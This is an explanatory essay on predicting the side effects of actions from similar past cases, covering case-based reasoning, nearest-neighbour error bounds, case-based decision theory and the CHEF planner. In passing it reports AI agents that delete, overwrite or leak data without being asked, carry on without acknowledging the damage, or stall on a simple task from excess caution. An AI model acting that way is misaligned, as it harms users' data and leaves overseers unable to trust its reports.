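# Predicting the Side Effects of Actions from Similar Past Cases, and Where This Fails for Novel Actions

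## Predicting what an action will do from similar past cases

Case-based prediction estimates what an action will do from the outcomes of similar past actions. It is one use of case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of Roger Schank's theory of human memory, published in 1982. The program keeps a collection of cases, called a case base. Each case records a situation, the action someone took and what followed. Given a new action, the program finds the most similar cases (retrieval), changes the recorded outcome to fit the present situation (adaptation) and returns the result as its prediction.

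People reason this way all the time. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a drilling engineer who has experienced two blowouts. When a critical combination of measurements recurs, the engineer recalls one of the blowouts, and may also remember the mistake that led to it and avoid repeating it. The method suits work for which nobody has a good theory. Lockheed, the aircraft maker, used such a system from 1990 to plan how to load a large oven that heat-treats aeroplane parts. Before then, only a few experienced people knew which parts could go in together.

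### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divided the method into a cycle of four steps, and later work has largely kept their division. They wrote of problems and solutions, which for prediction means that the problem is a situation plus a proposed action and the solution is a forecast of what will happen. This is a fair reading of their scheme because they count generating expectations as a form of problem solving. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, also lists projecting effects among the tasks that researchers had already given to case-based systems.

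1. *Retrieve.* The program describes the new situation by a set of features, searches the case base for matches and selects the best. A common way to score a match, as Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues explain in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (2006), is to compare the two situations feature by feature and take a weighted average, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
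2. *Reuse.* The program copies the old outcome or adapts it. Adapting takes knowledge of which differences matter, and Leake called this the central open challenge of the field, because rules for adapting cases demand much of the theory that the method was supposed to do without. Many systems left the job to a human user.
3. *Revise.* Someone tries the result in the real world, in a simulation or before a teacher, and the program repairs whatever proved wrong.
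4. *Retain.* The program stores the new experience, failures included, and adjusts how it will look cases up in future. CHEF, a cooking planner from the 1980s, kept a separate memory of failures for this purpose.

Revision works poorly for side effects because a program can learn only from outcomes that somebody notices. Aamodt and Plaza point out that the result of a medical treatment may take months to appear, and that the system has to mark the case as unevaluated until then. Software agents may also fail to notice damage that has already happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People tend to report the incidents that hurt them, so this figure doesn't show how agents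 behave in general. But an agent that stores its own experience without noticing the damage will record a harmful action as a success, and will later retrieve it as evidence that the action is safe.

The point is somewhat urgent because the cycle is back in use, now in agents built on large language models. *Memento* (2025) builds the cycle's steps into such an agent's decision process. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which agents distil lessons from their cases and reuse those lessons.

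### What the method assumes

Leake bases this approach on two assumptions. The first is that the world is regular, so similar problems have similar solutions. The second is that the types of problem an agent meets tend to recur, so future problems will resemble current ones.

Prediction from similar cases assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes and that new situations resemble past ones. Either assumption can fail without the other. If similar situations do not have similar outcomes, the program may find an excellent match and still predict wrongly. More cases will help little as long as it compares them by features that have no bearing on the outcome. Even in a perfectly regular world, new actions may keep arriving that are so unlike the stored cases that the nearest one is of no use, however accurate it is. A program that always uses its nearest cases will still make a forecast,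 and the forecast alone gives no sign of how remote those cases were. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe retrieving only cases above a set level of similarity, which allows the program to return nothing when no case is close enough.

According to Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, the tenet that "similar problems have similar solutions" holds in expectation, meaning on average, for simple scenarios, and experience in many real domains supports it. But an average is a poor guide to the rare action that destroys something. Error bounds can do better, though they require stronger assumptions. Leake and Wilson (1999) are more cautious, writing that nothing guarantees either kind of regularity, and that a system that starts with enough of both can lose it when its users, tasks or environment change.

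Leake is fairly hopeful about unfamiliar problems. He writes that as problems become more novel, the process shifts from simply reusing past cases towards creative problem-solving, as when commentators in the 1990s asked whether Bosnia would be another Vietnam. That seems right for inventing solutions, where someone can try an idea and repair it. It is less reassuring for side effects, because the real-world test of a prediction comes after the action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that when a software agent deletes a record, sends a message or completes a payment, the consequences can persist whatever the agent does next, and that an early irreversible step can limit later corrections.

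### Side effects and two kinds of similarity

A side effect is a consequence of an action that was not part of its goal. Many side effects are harmless, but some do damage. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which the language model GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, a software-based computer, and could not recover it. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, an agent found a folder of client contracts and shared the whole folder with two people without being asked.

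The change an action makes inside the software can be a poor guide to the action's effects outside it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sorted office tools by effect and put sending an email in the same class as deleting an event. Nobody can take an email back once the recipients have read it, "even though the mailbox only gains a message".

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of similarity. Surface similarity is likeness in objects, words or setting. Relational similarity is likeness in how the parts affect one another, especially in what causes what. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) illustrate the difference in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* with comparisons to water. Milk is like water in both ways. Heat is like water only in its relations, because it flows from hot to cold much as water flows downhill. A glass tabletop that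 gleams like water shares its look and little else. They treat both kinds of similarity as matters of degree.

Two office tasks can look alike but have different side effects. Saving an email draft and sending it involve the same text and window, and each adds one message to the mailbox, but only sending puts the words in front of another person. Tasks that look different can also have similar side effects. An engineer deletes a virtual machine in a cloud console, while a personnel officer closes a former employee's account in a staff directory. Both remove something that other people or programs may still depend on, and whatever depends on it stops working without warning.

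A system that learns from experience can rely on the wrong kind of similarity. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small language model on office tools, and it learned to ask almost always before doing anything irreversible. They then gave it an online shop's tools, which it had never seen. In 547 tasks, two trained versions made 24 and 37 payments, cancellations or refunds without asking, compared with 7 for the model before training. They concluded that the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the tools. The experiment did not use a case base, but a retrieval score based on names could lead to the same mistake.

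Surface features are useful because comparing them takes little computation, and things that look alike often act alike. Comparing structure takes much more computation but, as Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note, may find more relevant cases. They also report that several researchers doubt the basic premise that the most similar case is the most useful one.

### Three kinds of novelty

An action can be new to an agent in different ways, and the difference matters for what a case base can still contribute.

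A new combination joins familiar parts in a way the agent has not seen. Suppose an agent has often shared folders with mailing lists and has often added outside partners to mailing lists. It now shares a folder of contracts with a list that includes the partners. Each step is familiar, but outsiders can now read the contracts. The case base contains cases of both steps, so a program able to combine them could predict the result.

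A familiar action can have different effects when the environment changes. For example, an agent may have archived emails for years and restored them whenever someone asked. If the company then starts erasing archived mail after thirty days, retrieval will find hundreds of near-perfect matches, all of them out of date. This kind of novelty is hard to detect because the similarity scores stay as high as before.

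An action has a new mechanism when it causes its effects in a way no stored case shows. For example, an agent that has only ever edited documents might replace the password of a shared database. The change would look like another text edit, but that night every program still using the old password would stop working. No stored case connects an edit in one place with a failure in another, so the agent would need knowledge from another source or a reason to hold back.

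Whether an action is novel in this last sense depends on the agent's past cases. The password change would be routine for another agent that had a record of a similar outage. Success with new combinations is also weak evidence about new mechanisms, so each study below appears with the kind of novelty it tests.

### An example: merging two contacts

Suppose an office agent finds two entries for the same customer in the company address book and considers merging them. Its case base holds three past actions. It edited a contact and archived an email, both of which it could undo, and it deleted a calendar event, which it could not undo. The agent compares actions by four features.

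| Action | Item | Application | "Delete" in the command | Records selected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two contacts | contact | address book | no | two | to be predicted |
| Edit a contact | contact | address book | no | one | reversible |
| Archive an email | email | mail | no | one | reversible |
| Delete an event | event | calendar | yes | one | not reversible |

The agent scores each past case by the share of the four features that match the merge, weighting them equally. Editing a contact scores 3/4, archiving an email 1/4 and deleting an event 0. Editing a contact is the closest match, so the agent predicts that it can undo the merge, and goes ahead. The merge discards one of the two entries, and with it the history of calls with that customer, which the support team needs.

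Adding a fifth feature, whether a record ceases to exist, might have helped. It is true of the merge and the deleted event, and false of the other two. If this feature has weight *w* and the others each have weight 1, the edited contact scores 3/(4 + *w*) and the deleted event scores *w*/(4 + *w*), so the forecast switches to "not reversible" when *w* is greater than 3. The agent would have to give this one relational feature more weight than three surface features together.

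A deeper problem than the weight is that, to fill in the fifth feature for the merge, the agent must already know that merging discards a record, which is part of what it was trying to predict. Even with the right case, the deleted event, the agent can learn only that a loss can be permanent, not that another team's call history depends on a duplicate contact.

The merge is partly a new combination, since one command both edits and deletes. The harm comes from losing other people's data attached to the discarded record. None of the three cases shows harm happening this way, so the mechanism is new to this agent.

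### Where a prediction can fail

The prediction failed because none of the three cases in the table is relevant. Better matching might at most have produced a warning that the merge was permanent, but it could not have predicted the loss of the call history.

In a fourth case, the agent deleted a duplicate supplier from the purchasing system, and the buyers lost their order history. The agent needs this case to predict what the merge will do, but retrieval misses it. The deletion shares none of the table's four features with the merge, so it scores 0, while the edited contact still scores 3/4.

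The agent might also retrieve the supplier case but misapply it. It might reason that a merge, unlike a deletion, keeps a record, and conclude that the history will survive. Or it could refuse every merge, even of entries with no history attached. Excess caution can also make an agent fail its task. In *ClawsBench*, an agent given a simple find-and-replace task stopped to deliberate after a single tool call and scored zero.

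An observer who sees only a wrong forecast may not be able to tell whether the case base lacked the relevant case, the agent failed to retrieve it, or the agent retrieved it but misapplied it. The first problem requires more cases, the second a better measure of similarity, and the third better knowledge of which differences matter. The observer can check whether the case base holds the relevant case and, if it does, give that case to the agent directly. If the agent then predicts correctly, the original error was in retrieval.

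## The mathematics of predicting from similar cases

The office agent in the last section relied on its nearest case, the edited contact, and predicted wrongly. An inequality limits how large the error in such a prediction can be. It rests on one assumption about how fast harm can change as the description of an action changes.

### A bound on the error

We can describe an action and its setting by a list of features and treat the list as a point *x*. Let f(x) be the harm the action causes in that setting, and let dist(x, x′) be the distance between two descriptions. Nearest-neighbour prediction, the simplest form of case-based prediction, finds the stored case xᵢ closest to x and uses its recorded harm, f(xᵢ), as the forecast.

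Now assume that harm never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. For any two points:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × dist(x, x′)

Put the stored case xᵢ in place of x′, and the left side becomes the error of the forecast:

|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ L × dist(x, xᵢ)

That is the whole derivation. An agent that knows L can work out the right-hand side before it acts.

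Suppose the agent is again about to merge two contacts. Harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst the office could suffer), and L is 2. If the nearest case is an earlier merge at distance 0.1, the error is at most 0.2, so if that merge did harm of 0.1, the new one will do between 0 and 0.3. If the nearest case is a cancelled meeting at distance 0.8, the bound is 1.6, which is wider than the whole scale, so the case gives no information. The same is true of any case at distance 0.5 or more, because the bound is then at least 1.

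A cautious agent could act only when the recorded harm plus L times the distance stays below some limit. This rule would be a strict form of local generalization, the assumption that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar enough one. The assumption comes up again later, with the theorems on asking for help.

Many programs average the *k* nearest cases instead of using one. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, shows that a similar bound holds for this average. Apart from chance, the average is off by at most L times the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, because every case in it is at least that close. Chance adds a second error, since two identical merges may turn out differently if the support team happened to need the call history after only one of them. Averaging more cases reduces the error from chance but brings in more distant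 cases, and Kpotufe gives a procedure for choosing a *k* that balances the two errors.

In this version, f(x) is the average harm of an action. If an action does no harm 99 times out of 100 and causes the maximum harm of 1 once, its average harm is 0.01. This matters for rare accidents because even a perfect forecast of the average can't be used to predict which time the accident will happen.

The agent also has to estimate L. If two stored cases at distance 0.1 have harms that differ by 0.3, L is at least 3. Stored cases can give a lower bound in this way but never an upper bound, because harm may change fastest where the agent has no cases. This is close to true by definition when an action works through a new mechanism. An agent that has only edited documents will estimate a small L from its records, and nothing in those records will correct the estimate before the agent changes the database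 password.

### How many cases coverage takes

Suppose the designers want an error of at most 0.2 for every possible action, still with L = 2. Every action then needs a stored case within 0.1 of it. Let each action have *d* features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and let distance be the largest difference on any single feature (the maximum norm). Each stored case then covers a cube 0.2 wide, centred on that case. Five such cubes fit along each axis, so a grid of 5^d cases covers every possible action. No smaller set of cases can do so, since each case covers at most 0.2^d of the volume.

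| Features (d) | Cases needed at radius 0.1 | Cases needed at radius 0.05 | Factor of extra cases that halves the error when outcomes are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 16 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion | 4,096 |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | 10^20 | about 4.2 million |

An agent that stored one perfectly placed case every second would need about three million years to cover twenty features at the larger radius. Increasing the radius to 0.25 reduces the number of cases needed to about a million, but the error may then reach 0.5, which is half the scale.

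The grid also makes the method look better than it is, because real cases aren't evenly spaced. With two features and cases falling at random, it takes about 95 cases on average to put at least one in each of the 25 squares, and even then a new action may be up to 0.2 from the case in its square. Office records are probably less evenly spread than random cases, because they cluster around what the office does every day.

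The last column of the table follows from a rate that Kpotufe proves. With *n* noisy cases, the squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(2+d)) in the worst case, so halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many cases. This limit applies to every method that assumes only that f is Lipschitz, so a more sophisticated method than nearest neighbours can avoid it only if it uses further knowledge about f. The same limit applies to weather forecasters who wait for a past pattern that matches today's.

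### Fewer dimensions than features

The usual reply is that twenty recorded features rarely vary independently. A log of shared folders might record the number of recipients, their departments, their email domains, the number of notifications sent and so on, but nearly all of these follow from two facts, who is on the mailing list and how sensitive the folder is. The cases then lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the twenty-dimensional space. Covering that surface takes about 25 cases, or more if it curves a lot, instead of 9.5 × 10^13.

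Kpotufe proved that averaging nearest neighbours benefits from this automatically. The proof defines dimension locally, by how much of the data in a ball around x remains inside when the radius is halved. A quarter remains if the data evenly cover a flat sheet, which makes the dimension 2, and about a millionth remains if they evenly fill a space of twenty dimensions. The error bound uses this local dimension, however many features the log records. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) restates the result in terms of distance. Among n cases, the distance to the k-th neighbour shrinks roughly as (k/n)^(1/d), where d is the dimension around x, and the procedure does not need to estimate d.

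*Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for data on smooth curved surfaces, but its guarantee applies only when there are very many cases. One condition requires k to be at least 2^8 × D × log²(4/δ) × log n, where D is the number of recorded features and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With twenty features, a million cases and a 5% chance of failure, k would have to be about 1.4 million, which is more than the number of cases. A good rate therefore doesn't necessarily provide a usable guarantee about the next action. Constants in proofs of this kind tend to be pessimistic, though, and the method may work well with far fewer cases than the proof requires.

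The reply probably holds for most everyday office work, but it helps much less with novel actions. Kpotufe's bound depends on both the dimension near x and the share of past data that falls there, and it is tightest where a small ball around x holds many cases. A new combination may still lie on the sheet, between familiar cases, but the password change lies off it, in a direction along which the stored cases never varied. If the features capture that direction, the distance is large and the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. An agent whose features miss it will compute a small distance and rely on a false bound.

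### Similar in what respects?

The table of contacts in the last section contains this kind of failure. If distance is one minus the similarity score, the edited contact lies 0.25 from the merge, so with L = 2 the error should be at most 0.5. But the edit did no harm, while the merge lost a customer's call history, a harm the office might rate at 0.9. L = 2 is therefore too low for those four features, and the true value is at least 3.6. The deletion of the duplicate supplier, which did the same damage in the same way as the merge, lies at distance 1. The bound there is 2, and the agent would discard the case as irrelevant.

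The inequality is a theorem, but whether its assumption holds depends on the choice of features and their units. Measuring a delay in hours instead of days makes every difference in delay 24 times larger, and that alone can change which case is nearest.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that this dependence is unavoidable. Counting shared properties doesn't remove it, because if every class of things counts as a property, any two things share the same number of properties. In a world of ten things, each pair shares exactly 256. Counting only the important properties doesn't remove it either, because which properties are important depends on the purpose. At an airport, a bystander compares baggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by destination and owner. Goodman also imagines three glasses. Two hold colourless liquids,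 one water and the other hydrochloric acid, and the third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The two colourless glasses look most alike, but for someone thirsty, the two glasses of water are the similar ones.

Goodman applied the point to prediction. If several plotted measurements fall on a straight line, a new point further along would be like them because it lies on the same line. A new point well off the line would also be like them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. Whatever happens next will resemble the past in some way, so "the future will be like the past" rules nothing out until someone specifies the way.

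Specifying the respect in which two cases are similar creates a further difficulty, which seems to be the most serious one for a case base. Goodman observes that saying two things are similar in having a certain property only says that they both have it. Suppose an engineer explains that the merge resembles the supplier deletion because each removes a record to which other records are attached. The prediction then depends only on the statement about attached records, and calling the two cases similar adds nothing to it.

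Similarity scores can still be useful, because a case base records a short list of features rather than every possible class, and its designers can choose and weight those features for one purpose, such as predicting data loss. Goodman himself called similarity "as undependable as indispensable". But the argument does show that a score predicts side effects well when its features and weights, whether chosen by people or tuned by some process, already reflect some knowledge of what causes those effects.

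### Thresholds and changes in the world

Even with the right features, the bound fails wherever harm jumps. Suppose a shared drive deletes its oldest files once it goes over its storage limit. An upload that leaves the drive 99% full does no harm, and one that would take it to 101% does harm of 0.9. The two uploads are 0.02 apart, so with L = 2 their harms should differ by at most 0.04. No value of L is large enough to fix this, because the required L grows without limit as the uploads get closer to the threshold. These two require an L of 45, and a pair at 99.9% and 100.1% requires 450.

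The designers could repair this by adding a yes-or-no feature for going over the limit and placing its two values at least 0.45 apart, which allows a jump of 0.9 when L = 2. To do so, they must already know that the drive deletes files.

Missing features can break the bound even without a threshold. Merging two entries with years of calls attached and merging two empty ones have the same values for all four features in the contacts table. The distance between the two actions is therefore 0, but their harms differ, so no value of L satisfies the bound.

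A changed world adds a term of its own. Let f be the harm an action used to do and g the harm it does now. By the triangle inequality:

|g(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + L × dist(x, xᵢ)

Closer cases shrink only the second term. For the agent that had archived emails for years before the company began erasing them after thirty days, the second term is almost zero, and the first may span most of the scale. Including the date as a feature makes old cases count as more distant, which helps with gradual drift but not with a rule that changes overnight, because that change is a threshold in time.

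### Learning which features matter

A program can try to find good features and weights by itself. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, asked when that works. In their model the forecast is an average of past outcomes weighted by similarity, and similarity falls off quickly with distance:

s(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j. To choose the weights, the program leaves out each stored case in turn and predicts it from the rest. It searches for the weights that minimize the average squared error plus a fixed penalty for each feature used.

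This method works when there are many cases, few features and a continuous relationship between features and outcome. The program then picks out the informative features with high probability, and different people who follow the procedure arrive at nearly the same forecasts. When there are many features and few cases, several quite different sets of weights usually fit the past about equally well. Finding the best set is then also NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Argenziano and Gilboa contrast predicting when water will boil, where anyone can run more experiments, with predicting whether a revolution will succeed. Predicting the effects of routine office actions seems more like the boiling water problem, while predicting rare, severe accidents seems more like predicting a revolution.

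Their good result also assumes that past cases come from everywhere that new ones might. Novel actions violate that assumption, and the penalty then makes the problem worse. For example, one feature might be whether other programs log in with the text that the agent is editing. If the agent has only edited documents, the answer is no in every stored case. Changing the feature's weight then has no effect on any forecast of a past case, so the penalty drives the weight to zero. When the agent comes to the database password, the answer is yes for the first time, but the learned measure gives no weight to this feature, the only one that matters here.

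The prediction from the averaging formula also doesn't show how remote the cases are. If two stored cases have weighted squared distances of 100 and 110 from the new action, their similarities are e^−100 and e^−110, both practically zero. But the formula divides by their sum, so the nearer case receives over 99.99% of the weight, and the program returns that case's outcome just as it would for a perfect match. The formula is undefined only when every similarity is exactly zero, in which case Argenziano and Gilboa assign an arbitrary value.

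Another limit of a plain average is that, however the cases are weighted, it always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes that went into it. If no stored action did harm above 0.3, the forecast can't exceed 0.3. This limit applies even to new combinations of familiar actions. If sharing folders with mailing lists was harmless in past cases, and so was adding outside partners to a list, any average of those cases predicts no harm from doing both. To foresee that outsiders will read the contracts, the agent has to work out how one step affects the next, which requires adaptation.

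### Choosing acts by their record

An agent could skip the forecast and use its cases to choose an action directly. Two economists built a theory of decisions on this idea. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed that people facing uncertainty judge each act by how well it did in similar situations. A case is a triple (q, a, r): a past problem q, the act a that the person chose, and the result r. Facing a new problem p, the person gives each act the value

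U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

where s is the similarity of the two problems, u is the utility of the result, and the sum runs over the past cases in which the person chose act a. The person then takes the act with the highest value.

In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) explain that they wanted an alternative to expected utility theory because people in novel situations often can't list the possible states of the world, let alone their probabilities. Expected utility theory, the standard account, has a person assign a probability to every possible state. Their alternative, case-based decision theory, requires only a memory of what happened in past cases.

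Suppose the office agent has to deal with a duplicate contact and remembers three cases.

| Past act | Similarity of the problem | Utility of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Edit an entry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Delete an entry | 0.6 | −1 | −0.60 |

Editing has a value of 0.5 and deleting has a value of −0.6. The agent has never merged anything, so the sum for merging has no terms and equals zero. Merging therefore ranks above deleting only because it has no record.

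The zero assigned to an untried command is what Gilboa and Schmeidler call the aspiration level, not a forecast. While some familiar act scores above it, the person is content and tries nothing new. If a third edit goes badly, with similarity 0.9 and utility −0.7, the value of editing falls to −0.13. Merging, at zero, then ties for best with every other untried command, including one that erases the whole address book, and the theory leaves the choice among them arbitrary.

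Designers could make the agent more reluctant to try new acts by lowering the aspiration level. If the agent counts any result above −0.5 as satisfactory, editing scores 0.97 even after the bad edit, and the agent keeps editing. But the lower level affects all untried acts alike, so the agent still has no reason to prefer a merge to an erasure.

The 1996 article proves that such a decision maker will, in the long run, choose the best act almost every time if they face the same problem repeatedly, adjust their aspiration level towards the best average result so far, and occasionally raise it above that. The proof works because they end up trying every act. This is a poor way to learn about side effects, since one of the acts may erase the address book.

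### Similarity between acts

In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) call the zero that their original rule assigns to untried acts "not very plausible". They give the example of a woman looking for a house. One house on offer is in a neighbourhood where she used to own another. She has never lived in this house, so the original rule values it at zero, the same as a house in a part of town she doesn't know, even though her experience of the neighbourhood should count for something.

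Their remedy is to compare pairs, each made of a problem and an act:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r)

The sum now includes every case in memory, whatever act b the person chose in it. Comparing pairs of situations and acts allows for similarities that don't appear when either is compared alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare driving on the left in New York to driving on the right in London, since both put the driver against the traffic.

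This rule gives the merge its own value. In the original three cases, if the agent judges merging to be much like editing, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 to the two edits and 0.1 to the deletion, the merge scores 0.35 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.33, and the agent has a reason to go ahead. If it instead judges merging to be much like deleting, with similarities of 0.1 to each edit and 0.9 to the deletion, the merge scores 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.90 = −0.83. Both calculations use the same memory, so the difference comes entirely from the similarity function.

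The theory doesn't establish which similarity function is right, because it derives the function from the decision maker's own preferences. The decision maker ranks the available acts under different hypothetical results for the same past problems and acts. If the rankings meet five consistency conditions, some similarity function reproduces them. An agent that thinks a merge is like an edit can meet these conditions, and so can one that thinks it is like a deletion, because the conditions don't compare the rankings with what merges actually do.

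The method also does not forecast harm. When at least four acts are available, the preferences determine the similarities only up to a common scale and a common shift. The shift changes the value of every act by the same amount and does not affect the ranking, so a score of −0.83 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the other acts.

One of the five conditions, additivity, matters for new combinations. It requires that if two histories each favour an act, the two added together favour it as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler decline to call this a "canon of rationality" and concede that it can fail, as it does with the folder of contracts. Past folders reached the mailing list, which counts in favour of sharing this one with the list. The smooth addition of the outside partners to the list may also count in favour, as a sign that the list works. But together the two successes mean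 that the partners will receive the contracts. The 1997 rule permits negative similarities, so a designer could make those successes count against sharing, but only after working out by other means that sharing would leak the contracts.

The extension therefore lets an agent tell one untried act from another and use evidence from acts it has tried. This is valuable when the tried and untried acts work in the same way, but the similarity function has to specify which ones do. Gilboa and Schmeidler had mentioned another way to fill the gap in 1996, when they allowed memory to include other people's stories and hypothetical cases about what would have happened. The buyers' account of their lost order history would be such a story. A hypothetical case would also work if whoever imagines it knows that the calls are attached to the entry.

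## Planning programs that remember past failures

To use the theories in the last section, someone has to decide which actions work in the same way. CHEF, a program that plans Szechwan dishes, tries to infer this by generating explanations of its own failures. *Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) describes how CHEF learned to predict that vegetables would turn out soggy.

### Beef with broccoli

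CHEF starts with ten recipes. Its seven steps are a more detailed version of the four-step cycle. A user might, for example, ask for a stir-fried dish with beef and broccoli.

1. *Anticipate.* CHEF compares the request with its record of past failures. It finds nothing relevant, so it gives no warning.
2. *Retrieve.* It looks for one recipe that meets as many of the goals as possible, and picks beef with green beans.
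3. *Modify.* It replaces the green beans with broccoli and adds a step to chop it. The new recipe fries the beef for one minute, adds the broccoli and fries both for three minutes.
4. *Simulate.* A simulator stands in for the kitchen and applies hand-written rules to each step. One rule states that meat gives off liquid when stir-fried. Another states that crisp vegetables go soggy after more than two minutes of frying in liquid. The broccoli comes out soggy, although one of the plan's goals was crisp broccoli.
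5. *Repair.* CHEF traces the problem back to 4.8 teaspoons of liquid from the beef. It classes the liquid as a side effect, because it serves none of the recipe's goals. CHEF has three general remedies for a side effect that spoils something else in the same step, but can apply only one of them here, which is to split the step. The repaired recipe fries the broccoli alone, takes it out, fries the beef and returns the broccoli for the last half minute.
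6. *Assign blame.* CHEF works out which parts of the request led to the failure. The rule about liquid covers all meat, so CHEF blames meat and not just beef. The rule about sogginess covers only crisp vegetables, so CHEF blames those and not vegetables in general. It stores a warning for any request that combines meat, a crisp vegetable and stir-frying.
7. *Store.* CHEF saves the repaired recipe under its ingredients and type of dish, and also under the problem it avoids.

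CHEF did not predict this first failure. It had a close match and made a reasonable substitution, but it found the problem only when it ran the plan. Hammond accepts this limit, writing that a planner of this kind can anticipate only interactions it has seen before.

The limit matters little when the broccoli is simulated, but it matters more when an office agent's first failure erases a customer's call history. Hammond (1987), in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail*, notes that the same repair method also works on plans whose faults are found before anyone runs them. But if the failure is the first of its kind, the fault has to be found by something other than the memory of failures, such as a simulator or a person who knows the system.

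### Chicken with snow peas

Later, a user asks for stir-fried chicken with snow peas. Chicken is a meat and snow peas are a crisp vegetable, so CHEF retrieves the stored warning before choosing a recipe. It adds "avoid soggy vegetables" to its goals and then searches for a recipe.

CHEF retrieves its recipe for beef with broccoli, which contains neither chicken nor snow peas. It also has a recipe for chicken with peanuts, and Hammond reports that without the warning it would have started from that one and produced soggy snow peas. CHEF ranks avoiding the failure above matching an ingredient because swapping an ingredient is usually easier than repairing an interaction between steps. It puts chicken and snow peas into the beef recipe and still fries them separately.

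This lets the program retrieve a useful plan that looks quite different from the request. In another example, a strawberry soufflé collapses because the chopped fruit releases liquid, and CHEF fixes the recipe by adding more egg white. When a user later asks for a soufflé with kirsch, a cherry brandy, CHEF retrieves the strawberry recipe because both ingredients add liquid to the batter.

The index has to record the cause of a failure as well as the harm. Hammond makes this point against PANDORA, an earlier planner that recorded only which goal had failed. If fetching a newspaper in the rain would get PANDORA wet, it adds a raincoat to the plan. It would also suggest a raincoat for wading into a flooded basement, because the harm is the same and it doesn't represent where the water comes from.

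An index of this kind could have helped the office agent that wanted to merge two contacts. Suppose the agent had explained why deleting the duplicate supplier lost the buyers' order history, and had stored a warning to recall whenever an action discards a record that has other records attached to it. The merge does this, so the agent would have recalled the supplier case despite its similarity score of 0.

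To do this, the agent needs a rule that attached records disappear with the record they belong to, and another that a merge discards a record. Without the second rule, it would store the warning correctly but fail to apply it to the merge.

### How much came from the cases

The programmer had written the two rules that explain the soggy broccoli into the simulator before CHEF planned its first dish, so everything needed to predict the failure was already there. CHEF did not consult the rules while planning, because the simulator was meant to represent the outside world.

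Without its rules, CHEF would have a record that beef with broccoli came out soggy, but no way to tell whether the cause was the beef, the garlic, the sugar or the three minutes of frying. It could warn only about dishes similar to the failed one, and someone would have to choose how to measure similarity.

Hammond uses IPP to show what can go wrong when a program generalizes without causal knowledge. IPP learned from news stories and formed categories from whatever features kept recurring. In every story it read about a bombing by the Irish Republican Army, two people died, so it made two deaths part of the category. CHEF avoids this mistake and can learn from a single failure, because it leaves out of its warning any feature that plays no part in the explanation of the failure.

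Each warning therefore applies as widely as the rules behind it, which Hammond calls "generalizing to the level of the rules". If the programmer had written the rule about liquid for beef only, CHEF would not have warned about the chicken, and if the rule had covered every ingredient, CHEF would have raised far too many warnings. The generalization from beef to chicken was correct because a person had already decided that all meats behave alike in a wok.

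If CHEF had its rules but no memory of failures, the simulator would still predict soggy snow peas, but only after CHEF had built a complete recipe. CHEF would then have to repair the same fault in every new dish.

The cases therefore provided an earlier warning and a repair that had already worked. They also identified a combination of rules that mattered, which saves work when there are many rules, since a simulator with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might interact. But the causal knowledge, which is most relevant to predicting side effects, came almost entirely from the rules.

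This division also limits what CHEF's success implies about novelty. Chicken with snow peas is a new combination, but it fails in a way the program has already explained. A failure caused by a new mechanism would be one that no rule describes, and it can't happen in the simulator because the rules determine everything there. Hammond writes that CHEF "can always explain the failures it encounters". It can do this because the same rules produce the failures and explain them.

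In a real kitchen, a cook might report that a dish had turned bitter for a reason CHEF's rules did not cover. CHEF could not then explain the failure, so it could not identify which features should trigger a warning. It could still store the recipe as a failure, but that would help it avoid only dishes that looked much the same.

Indexing by failure is useful only if someone notices each failure and explains it correctly, which takes more than a log of what happened. If the world changes, an old explanation can also keep producing warnings after it has stopped being true. Hammond's examples do not test this, because the rules of the simulated kitchen stay fixed.

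### What the recipes show

CHEF created 21 new recipes from its ten starting ones, and Hammond describes 20 of them individually. By his account, a warning came up for ten of these 20, and CHEF avoided the predicted failure in all ten. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, including in cases such as the kirsch soufflé, where surface similarity would have been little help.

Eight of the 20 failed in their first simulated run, and some of those failures came from earlier lessons:

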